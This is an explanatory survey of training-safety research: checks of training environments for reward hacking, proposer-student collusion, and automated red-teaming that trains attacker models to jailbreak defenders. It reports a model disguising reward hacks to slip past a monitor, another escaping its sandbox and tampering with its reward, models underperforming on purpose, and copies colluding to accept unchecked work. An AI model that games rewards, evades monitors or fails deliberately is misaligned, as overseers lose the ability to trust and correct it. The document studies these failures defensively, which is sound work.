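Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described in two 2026 documents how it checks training environments, which combine tasks with the software that runs and grades them. In its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it evaluates environments before training to find opportunities for reward hacking and mismatches between instructions and rewards. These checks found many problems but missed some, and Anthropic hasn't quantified how well they work. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic tested whether any environments might reward a model for seeking power. None scored highly, and human reviewers found nothing concerning in the highest-scoring ones.

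The same update describes a test of an automated check against deliberate evasion. The check monitors a model's behavior during training and detected about 90% of the reward hacks that Anthropic tried. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to disguise hacks that the monitor reliably caught. The model never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue when it had one attempt at each, but it succeeded for about 40% of them when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning.

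Anthropic doesn't train models against the monitor, so it considers this second test unrealistically harsh. But a proposer that is rewarded only when its tasks pass a gate is trained against that gate. It may get far more than 50 attempts, though it wouldn't normally see the gate's reasoning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an automated review of all the company's environments, with people deciding what to do about the ones it flagged. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and asked the staff responsible for each environment to test and fix it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

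During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss, and has kept some high-risk environments out of training until someone can review them manually.

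Anthropic says that environments which allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. To see how bad this could get, its researchers trained a large model on 80 real environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. In a companion post, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, they report that the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, and that they found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. The experiment shows the harm a badly contaminated training distribution can do, but it doesn't show the effect of a few bad environments in a large and mostly sound distribution, because the researchers chose all 80 for their flaws.

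Impossible tasks are more dangerous when the grader is weak. In the mazes, a walled-off goal wasted the student's time, but with a weak grader, an impossible task rewards the student only for cheating. If the student cheats successfully in one attempt out of eight, its recorded solve rate is 0.125, and a rule based on solve rates will treat the task as hard but feasible. To keep such a task out, the gate has to check how the student succeeded as well as how often.

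## Whether task-setters and students collude

A gate on training tasks is harder to defend when the model that sets the tasks and the model that attempts them both gain from bad ones. Whether both gain depends on which of the trained roles share an interest.

The proposer can ally with a helper against the student. Researchers have observed this in PAIRED, where the adversary (the proposer) and the antagonist (the helper) both kept receiving reward on round tracks that the student never learned to drive.

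The proposer and the student can also both earn rewards in a way the designer doesn't want. *Survive or Collapse* reports a student that always gave the same wrong answer and earned close to the maximum reward for agreeing with itself. The proposer was scored against Python's output, and it also earned close to the maximum because the student's answer was wrong.

The quality rating that Kuba and colleagues gave to both roles creates a similar opportunity for collusion in principle. If R is the reward model's score and Q the quality rating, the student earns R + Q and the proposer earns -R + Q on average. The total is 2Q, so the two roles can raise it only by getting higher ratings from the frozen model that judges quality, perhaps with easy, tidy exchanges. Kuba and colleagues don't report this happening.

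Finally, when the same model plays both roles, it might learn to favor the total of the two rewards. This is only a prediction for task-setting. The closest observation comes from *PROVE* (2026), which studies agents that check work. Two copies of the same model colluded in 65% of episodes, meaning that both accepted the work without consulting the log that would have verified it.

Some of the exploits people worry about benefit only the task-setter, so they aren't collusion. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B model both to plant bugs in real programs and to repair them, then analysed what a sufficiently intelligent bug-planter could do. It could write a test that passes at random, with whatever probability earns it the most reward. It could also stick to one narrow kind of task, such as long multiplication,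 and add digits as the student improves.

Wei and colleagues derived these strategies from the rules of the game and did not observe them. They note that even a superintelligent proposer might not find them if it were unaware of its own situation. The narrow version is the more realistic worry, since Wolf and colleagues' teacher had already drifted towards sorting problems.

### Adding up the two rewards

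Absolute Zero is a good test of the shared-weights worry, because Zhao and colleagues state a single objective for both roles. The model is meant to maximise the proposer's reward plus λ times the student's reward, where λ is a constant that balances the two. For a task with a solve rate p strictly between 0 and 1, the average total is

(1 - p) + λp = 1 + (λ - 1)p.

If λ is greater than 1, the total rises with p, so a model that maximised it would choose easy tasks. At λ = 2, a half-learned task (p = 0.5) is worth 1.5 and a mastered one (p = 1) is worth 2. Giving the proposer nothing for mastered tasks doesn't prevent this, because the student's share is still worth λ. If λ is less than 1, the model would choose hard tasks. At λ = 0.5, a task with p = 0.1 is worth 0.95 and one with p = 0.9 is worth 0.55.

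The preference for hard tasks has a limit, because the software estimates p from a handful of attempts. A very hard task often produces no successes at all, and then it earns nothing. With eight attempts, the expected total is

1 + (λ - 1)p - (1 - p)⁸,

which peaks at p ≈ 0.33 when λ is 0.5. The proposer's reward alone peaks at about 0.26. Wei and colleagues, whose reward has nearly the same shape, put the best solve rate for their bug-planter at around 0.2.

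The tipping point also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues subtract 0.5 for an answer that is wrong but well formatted. If every answer is well formatted, the student's average reward becomes 1.5p - 0.5, and the model would switch from hard tasks to easy ones at λ = 2/3 instead of 1.

When λ is below the tipping point, the total rises if the student does worse on a task that the proposer has already set, so a model that actually maximised the total would sometimes fail on purpose. For example, with the simple scoring and λ = 0.5, a student that could solve a task 90% of the time would raise the total from 0.55 to 0.9 by solving it only 20% of the time.

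### What reaches the weights

The training algorithm doesn't maximise the total directly. It gives each response an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update reinforces that response:

A = (r - μ) / σ.

Here r is the reward for that response in its own role, and μ and σ are the average and spread of rewards for the same role and task type. A proposed task therefore receives credit of 1 - p, and an answer receives credit based on whether it is right. Neither role receives credit for the other's reward, which removes the proposer's incentive to set easy tasks and the student's incentive to fail. The constant λ doesn't appear in the formula.

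This makes Absolute Zero much less prone to collusion than its stated objective suggests. The available evidence is consistent with this. Chae and colleagues gave 800 questions from different stages of a run to both the trained 7B model and the original one. Questions from later in training were harder, so the proposer wasn't drifting towards easy tasks. But this result doesn't show which explanation is right, because an objective with a small λ would also favor hard questions.

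Shared weights still connect the roles less directly, since an update for one role also changes how the model behaves in the other. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one model to both write and solve optimisation problems. It argues that learning to write valid formulations helps the model solve problems, and vice versa. These side effects could also be harmful, but nothing steers them towards a higher total reward.

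Keeping the two roles' credit separate also seems to matter for stability. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one model plays both sides of competitive games, and each side has its own baseline (the average written as μ above). Without separate baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics dropped from 35% to 12% at around step 150. *SPIRAL* attributes this to noisy updates.

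### Separating the roles

A developer could break one of the connections between the task-setter and the student by giving them separate weights, making their rewards strictly opposed, or no longer training one of them.

*Survive or Collapse* identifies two connections between the roles' objectives. The proposer affects which tasks the student trains on, and the student's performance affects the proposer's reward. Using separate weights prevents only the side effects of sharing weights, so both connections remain. PAIRED's adversary and antagonist were separate networks, and so were the models in *CompassPlay* when the teacher learned to copy old theorems.

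Using separate models may be worthwhile when the two roles need opposite habits. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacker that writes prompts to make a defender misbehave. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender, and that training can also go wrong if the attacker learns to refuse. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against a 7B defender on three collections of prompts, for AdvGame and for Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles.

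| Training | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with preferences, fixed attacker | Separate | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame with preferences | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The version in the bottom row also trains on comparisons between pairs of responses and generates its training data with a smoothed copy of the model, so separation may not account for all of its large improvement. The version with GRPO is the closest match to Self-RedTeam. It nearly halves the success rate on WildJailbreak and improves the other two only a little. This comparison still changes both the weights and the rewards, so it can't show how much separate weights contributed.

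La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, use an intermediate design in which the attacker and the defender share a frozen model but each has its own trained adapter, a small set of additional weights. Both roles improved in training, so a developer can avoid most of the sharing without training two full models.

The most direct way to prevent collusion is to give the task-setter and student opposed rewards, so that one can gain only if the other loses. But this works only when there are two players. PAIRED's game is zero-sum overall, yet two of its three players still formed an alliance.

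Zero-sum rewards also leave the task-setter and student with no common interest in sensible tasks, which is why Kuba and colleagues added their quality rating. Paulus and colleagues similarly object that if the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender trained only for safety can reach an optimum by refusing everything, so even a perfect equilibrium doesn't guarantee a useful model.

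*Search Self-play* (2025) combines competitive and cooperative incentives. One model both writes search questions and answers them. The two roles compete over whether the solver finds the answer, but they cooperate when the solver works from retrieved documents, because a good question should then be answerable. This cooperation serves the developer, who would lose it by ruling out every interest the roles share. The paper found it inefficient to optimise both objectives together.

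A frozen partner can't learn to cooperate in an exploit, but in most of the comparisons it also made a worse partner:

- When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to follow the required format, attacks succeeded about twice as often on WildJailbreak.
- *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains models on board and card games, found that students trained against a fixed opponent did much worse on other games.
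- In *GeoX* (2026), where a model sets itself questions about geographic images, questions from the untrained base model gave worse results than full self-play.
- Wei and colleagues' student learned less from a fixed stock of bugs from earlier runs than from new bugs.
- OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) found that attackers trained in self-play improved a defender's robustness more scalably than frozen ones.

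As a compromise, a developer can train the two roles in turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes the attacker while the defender trains, then swaps them. Each role trains against a fixed opponent for a while, but over many rounds the two can adapt to each other much as they would if they trained together.

*PROVE* suggests that a developer may not need to train both partners to reduce collusion. It trained a model to check evidence before accepting work, then paired it with a copy of the original model that lacked this training. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 8.5% because it required both to accept. The same logic might apply to a proposer and a student, since an exploit that needs both fails if either refuses.

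### A student that fails on purpose

A student could also influence its training without the proposer's help. Suppose it can solve a kind of task half the time but is disposed to avoid getting better at it. The table shows how three scoring rules would score such a task, depending on how the student performs. The regret column assumes an independent antagonist that scores 0.9. These numbers are inferred from the scoring rules, not measured in an experiment.

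| Student's performance | p | p(1-p) | 1-p, but zero if p is 0 or 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest effort | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One success in eight | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Fails every attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the student fails every attempt at a task, both rules based on its own solve rate score the task at zero, so the task is no longer favored. Under GRPO, the student would learn nothing from any copies that still entered training.

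The strategy is fragile, however. Under Absolute Zero's rule, a single success in eight attempts makes the task more valuable to the proposer than honest effort would, and the update strongly reinforces that success. A student that succeeded by mistake in 1% of its attempts would have at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight.

Rewarding the adversary for regret reverses the incentive, because the adversary's reward rises the more often the student fails a task that the antagonist can do. This is an argument for PAIRED that Dennis and colleagues don't make, but it holds only if the antagonist is independent of the student. If the antagonist were a copy of the student, inclined to fail the same tasks, both would fail and regret would be zero. A regret estimate based on the student's own best score would be just as easy to manipulate.

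### Whether models do this

The most direct evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who studied exploration hacking on fixed sets of tasks. They trained 14B models to underperform in particular areas of coding and biology, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden ability. Some of the models continued to do badly in the chosen area while maintaining or improving their performance elsewhere. In one experiment, accuracy in that area fell even though training rewarded accuracy.

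The researchers had deliberately trained in this behavior. A model that they only instructed to underperform on one coding test returned to normal within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500. Jang and colleagues also note that in earlier work with "password-locked" models, which hide an ability by imitating a weaker model, reinforcement learning mostly succeeded in recovering the ability.

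The researchers then tested leading companies' models without training them to underperform. When a prompt said only that the model was in reinforcement learning, most models answered honestly or held back for safety reasons, for example to avoid revealing dangerous biology. When the prompt also supplied a motive and a strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy dropped by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. For most models, though, the main reason for underperforming was still safety rather than a wish to avoid training.

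In another version, 12 models could find the same information by reading files. A judge model classed 23.3% of trials as exploration hacking when the files gave full information, and 17.9% when they gave the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. That conclusion seems a little generous given the 17.9%, although even in those trials the models could read about their training. Many models reasoned about the situation without acting on it. These tests didn't involve any training either, so they don't show whether a model would keep up the behavior long enough to affect what it learned.

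### Failures that need no strategy

A sceptic can reply that the failures seen in actual self-play have simpler explanations than collusion. PAIRED's adversary could stay on round tracks without planning to. Separate baselines prevented the collapse in *SPIRAL*, which might have looked like a student that had stopped trying. Changing how the algorithm calculates averages would be unlikely to stop a deliberate strategy.

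When Wei and colleagues asked their model only to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, as if it were going easy on itself. The model is rewarded as both bug-planter and repairer, and the total slightly favors easy bugs. With a solve rate s between 0 and 1, the bug-planter earns 1 - 1.8s and the repairer earns 2s - 1 on average, for a total of 0.2s. But the bugs improved without any change to the rewards when the prompt asked the model to remove substantial pieces of code. Making the bug-planter's reward depend on the solve rate made little difference. Wei and colleagues think the solve rate is too noisy for the model to learn much from, in which case the model presumably wouldn't learn to collude from it either.

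The sceptic is probably right about the failures seen so far. This is less reassuring about future models, because a developer could not tell from the training record alone whether a student was failing on purpose.

Jang and colleagues tested several ways to detect or reverse such behavior. Training on correct examples restored the hidden ability quickly, in as few as ten steps in one case. Adding a little random noise to the weights temporarily improved coding performance in the area where the model was holding back, but hurt it elsewhere. A monitor that saw only the models' final outputs could also distinguish them from smaller models that were truly less capable. All of these tests used models whose underperformance came from narrow training and which reasoned openly about it, so the methods may work less well on a model that hides its reasoning. Correct examples are also least likely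 to be available for the hardest tasks, where a solve rate of zero is least suspicious.

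## Whether automated red-teaming covers the attacks that matter

Even a task-setter that never colludes with the student can leave out the tasks that matter most. In automated red-teaming, the defender model trains to resist prompts that an attacker model writes. After deployment, people will choose their own attacks, so the training protects the defender only if the attacker model's prompts resemble theirs.

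The training loop usually has four steps:

1. The attacker reads a description of some harmful behavior and writes several prompts meant to elicit it.
2. The defender answers each prompt.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The attacker earns a reward if it is.
4. The attacker trains on its rewards. The successful prompts become training data for the defender, with a refusal as the preferred answer.

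Developers also mix in harmless requests, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The attacker is a worst-case adversary, the kind that drifted towards impossible tasks in the mazes. Impossible tasks are much less of a problem here, because the defender can always refuse a harmful request, and refusing passes unless the judge scores it wrongly.

### The case for training an attacker

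Without a trained attacker, developers collect attacks, train the model to refuse them, and start again when people find new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, object that this leaves the defender permanently behind. A trained attacker can respond to each change in the defender within the same training run, far faster than people can write new tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) supports the concern about fixed tests. It found that attacks that adapted to the model did far better than static ones, and that a release that repaired one weakness became more vulnerable elsewhere.

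Liu and colleagues developed Self-RedTeam, the shared-weights method that Paulus and colleagues compared with their own, and gave an equilibrium argument for it. Suppose the judge scores each exchange, the defender tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores 0. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average score can't be negative, because the defender could switch to refusing everything. No prompt can produce a negative score, because the attacker would switch to that prompt and make the average negative. Every answer therefore scores at least 0, which Liu and colleagues count as safe.

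"Safe" here means only that the judge approves. The argument also assumes an attacker that would find any prompt that works, however unusual. An attacker that keeps trying variations on one idea is far from the equilibrium, even if its success rate has stopped changing.

The practical results are good but uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 26,000 requests to rewrite, half harmful and half harmless, and also rewarded it for getting the defender to refuse a harmless one. On WildJailbreak, training reduced the success rate of attacks on a 14B model from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% for a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks.

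Three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model also succeeded less often against the 14B model after Self-RedTeam training. The success rates of the two that use a single prompt fell from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 11%. The third, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam had trained the model only on single prompts.

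*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker and defender as separate models. Its best attacker, which could use up to five turns, got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 for about 90% of test requests. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models it had never trained on. Models that researchers had only stripped of their safety training were much worse attackers, with success rates between 11% and 55%. A model evidently has to learn how to find attacks, and it can do so in the training loop.

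The table shows how often attacks from four existing collections succeeded against a 7B defender.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| With a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| With a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

The stronger attacker produced a stronger defender, but training helped least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests this is because its attacker had come to use a narrow set of approaches, so the defender never trained against anything like the DAN jailbreaks.

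### Attackers that repeat themselves

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the idea of using reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a classifier for toxic text as the judge. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), this kind of training leads the attacker to keep producing nearly the same successful attack.

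Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI proposed separating the choice of goal from the attack. A language model first writes thousands of specific goals or extracts them from existing data. For each goal, it also writes a yes-or-no question that defines success for the judge. The attacker then trains on these goals, with a reward for staying close to a sample prompt for each one.

In a further version, the attacker makes five attempts in a row at the same goal, and each attempt earns more reward if it differs from the earlier ones. The attacker could make its attempts look varied by putting a new topic into an old template. To prevent this, the strictest version removes the part of each prompt's numerical representation that reflects its topic and compares only the rest, which roughly captures its style.

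The table compares these methods with earlier ones in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean that the attacks are less alike.

| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also rewarded for novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on specific goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
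| Specific goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Specific goals, repeated attempts, new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded only for success produces attacks with almost no variety. The new methods recover about half of the untrained attacker's diversity, and more for diversity of style, but lower success by 7 to 17 points.

However, success in this table means OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged the answer. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the success rate was 15% for the attacker that made one attempt and 3% for those that made several. The reward included both the classifier's score and the goal-specific question, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. Giving an attacker a long list of goals therefore doesn't guarantee that it will pursue them. Beutel and colleagues also note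 that the novelty-rewarded attacker's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite its better diversity score.

The method worked better for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output to divert an AI agent from its user's request. No general classifier can recognise a successful attack, because an answer that suits one user's request may be a hijacked answer to another's, so the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. Attackers trained on web pages succeeded 32% to 42% of the time when Beutel and colleagues tested them on tool outputs, and their attacks were nearly as diverse as the untrained attacker's. This result is more encouraging for agent developers than the one for harmful requests, even though the success rates are lower.

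### Tracing the narrowing

Two studies from November 2026 examine how the narrowing develops. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14B attacker and a smaller defender together three times. The main measure was diversity retention:

retention = average distance between the trained attacker's prompts for the same request ÷ the same average for the untrained attacker.

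A retention of 1 means that training left the variety unchanged. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the attacks had become much more successful.

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looks for the cause. In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. One run updates the defender after every second iteration, another never updates it, and a third updates it but halves the attacker's learning rate. The success rates below are for attacks on the original, untrained defender.

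| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

At iteration 12, training the defender seemed to have preserved most of the attacker's variety. By iteration 24, that advantage had almost disappeared. The slower attacker kept more variety but had also learned less.

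Tava thinks the narrowing comes mainly from rewarding success alone. For example, suppose an attacker uses two approaches equally often, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The average reward is 0.55, so under GRPO the first approach averages 0.05 above it and the second 0.05 below. Training favors the first, even though the second works half the time. If each round multiplied an approach's share by its relative success, the first would make up about 99% of attacks after 24 rounds.

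The attacker seems to have come to favor one opening even though others worked nearly as well. In the last few iterations with the co-trained and frozen defenders, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with this opening succeeded about 60% of the time, and those with other openings succeeded about half the time. The defender would therefore get little practice against attacks with other openings.

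Tava also found that, at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. This held even when the defender never changed, so the attacker's preference for certain approaches didn't depend on the defender blocking the others.

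The study also found evidence against some other explanations for why the attacker's prompts became less varied. The program trains the attacker on a random sample of its prompts, but that sample was about as varied as the full set. Very large updates weren't necessary for the narrowing, because the slower attacker narrowed without them for most of its run. Longer prompts accounted for part of the measured decline in variety, but not all of it.

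The evidence against the reward is still indirect, because Tava never changed the reward. Tava also ran each condition only once. The runs with co-trained and frozen defenders had identical settings until the first defender update, but by then their retention already differed by 0.16, so chance could explain some of the large gap at iteration 12. Beutel and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They changed the reward, and diversity rose from 0.02 to 0.15 while success fell only from 96% to 86%. But they changed several other parts of the training at the same time, so their result can't show which change mattered.

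### Whether an adapting defender keeps the attacker moving

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about training the attacker and defender together. In principle, once the defender learns to refuse one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. They had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. When both trained through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

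Tava found that an adapting defender only delayed the narrowing, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* also reports that its attacker narrowed during joint training. Differences between the experiments might explain this. Liu and colleagues' attacker rewrote requests from a pool of 26,000 and was rewarded for preserving their intent, while Tava's attacker reused the same 96 requests and had no such reward. Tava's defender also made only about 12 small training steps after every two attacker updates. A defender that learns so slowly puts little pressure on the attacker to change an approach that works.

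Even the more varied attacker covered only a small part of the list. Liu and colleagues calculate an effective number of tactics, which would be 35 if the attacker used every tactic equally often. It was 1.9 with a fixed defender and 4.6 under self-play.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tried two remedies for entropy collapse, which also affected PAIRED's adversary. An entropy bonus increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept the attacker's wording varied, but the attacker's dominant strategy stayed the same. An attacker can phrase one strategy in many ways, much as R-Zero's proposer reworded the same math problem.

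The paper therefore suggests rewarding the attacker for new strategies, giving it several different sets of instructions, and adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training. The last idea seems the safest, since it would protect the defender even if the attacker kept to a narrow range of attacks. The attacker would also no longer choose all the defender's training tasks.

### An attacker for any goal

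A developer might instead train one attacker to pursue whatever goal someone describes to it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried this at NVIDIA with an 8B model in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. For each goal, a larger model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for the judge. The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals, mostly about offensive text, then tested it on six new ones, such as getting a model to write code that depends on nonexistent software packages.

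Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the familiar goals and from 21% to 29% on the new ones. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on the new goals, so some of its skill carries over. But the gain on familiar goals was much larger, and success on some of the new goals peaked early in training, which suggests that the attacker was specialising in the goals it had seen. The results for familiar and new goals aren't strictly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and fixed programs judged the new ones. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training because the larger model had changed the goal so much that the program no longer checked for it.

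On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the trained attackers, although the more successful trained attackers tended to be more diverse. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. It improved both diversity and success on new goals in some runs, but in others training collapsed and produced very poor attackers. A developer who adds such a reward should expect to discard some runs.

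### Fooling the judge

The attacker earns a reward when the judge reports harm, even if the defender did nothing wrong. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may therefore learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge instead of the defender, and they call this an open problem.

As the defender improves, a larger share of the attacker's reward can come from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If half of all attacks succeed, about 5% of the successes the judge reports are false. If the defender improves until only 2% of attacks succeed, about 71% are false, and the defender trains mostly on prompts it had already handled well.

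Padmakumar and colleagues saw little reward exploitation with their varied goals and rubrics, and believe the variety helped to prevent it. In earlier experiments, they trained each attacker on a single goal and used one simple detector as the judge. Those attackers exploited the reward more often, and their attacks were less complex. The malware detector, for instance, only checked whether the answer contained code, so a harmless program could count as a success. A narrow judge can therefore be worse than a broad one if it checks for the wrong thing, although Beutel and colleagues saw hints that narrower questions reduced the problem.

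*Learning to Attack and Defend* found that attackers in long conversations often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the defender, so it gave those attempts a score of zero. It also gave the defender zero for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which is a simple way to evade the judge. Like the filters in self-play, these fixed rules stop only the tricks their designers anticipated.

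Liu and colleagues offer better evidence that their defender's gains were real. They trained a 7B model with one judge, and it still became safer when evaluated with others. When they replaced the training judge with a newer one from another company, the results improved on 8 of 11 safety measures. If the model had merely learned the first judge's quirks, results that depended on that judge should have got worse. Tava had no second judge, so the opening its attacker used most may have worked partly because it made the judge more likely to call the answers harmful.

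### Lessons from Go

The board game Go is a cleaner test of whether a system that trains against itself learns to resist attacks from others, because the rules determine who wins and nobody can fool the judge. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself and is far better than any human player. Self-play should in theory have exposed its weaknesses, since an idealised form of self-play provably reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

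In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The programs could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, further training produced an adversary that lured KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength and took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

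The adversary played badly by ordinary standards and lost to human amateurs, which helps explain why self-play had not exposed the weakness. KataGo had trained against strong players much like itself, which were unlikely to attempt such a strange plan. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also suspect that self-play contributes to the problem, because training against a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

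Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added hand-made positions with rings of stones to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack the program and the program then learned to resist it. For the third, they trained a program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was at fault. The table shows how often their most successful adversaries beat each program when it used 65,536 steps of search per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

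| Defense | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Different neural network | 78% |

The nine-round defense is the closest to training an attacker and defender together. With a modest amount of search, each new version of the program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. It would have seemed nearly secure to someone who tested it only against those adversaries. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, and it won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps. The adversary won only 4% when the program used 4,096 steps, so the defense did make attacks harder.

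All the adversaries in the nine rounds used some form of the ring attack. To a human, the differences between forms were subtle and none was much harder to counter than another, but the program had to learn to counter each one almost separately. This suggests that a trained attacker may fail to protect the defender either because it never finds a weakness, or because it finds one but the defender learns to resist only the version it has seen.

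Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending a Go program against a fixed attack takes little computing, and that training it against a large enough variety of attacks might make it secure. But those attacks are hard to produce. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. They suggest finding attacks faster, training against a population of opponents, or updating the program while an adversary is still searching for a weakness.

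Later work on a different kind of attack suggests the same conclusion. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied self-play agents in small poker games and other simple environments, and let an adversary remove some of the agents' available moves. Longer training didn't help the agents recover. Within one family of poker games, a targeted adversary's advantage over random removal was greater in larger games.

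Language models may be easier to defend than Go programs in one respect, because they can refuse a request that looks suspicious, while a Go program has to move and every move might be a mistake. But a model that refuses too often is useless, and an agent reading a web page may not recognise a hidden instruction as a request. The range of possible attacks is also much wider than in Go, where the adversary can only place a stone or pass.

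The Go results suggest freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it, which is a stricter test than most red-teaming studies use. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested its defenders on existing collections of prompts. Liu and colleagues went further by using attacks that adapt to the defender. The most successful of these attacked over several turns, which the defender had never faced in training.
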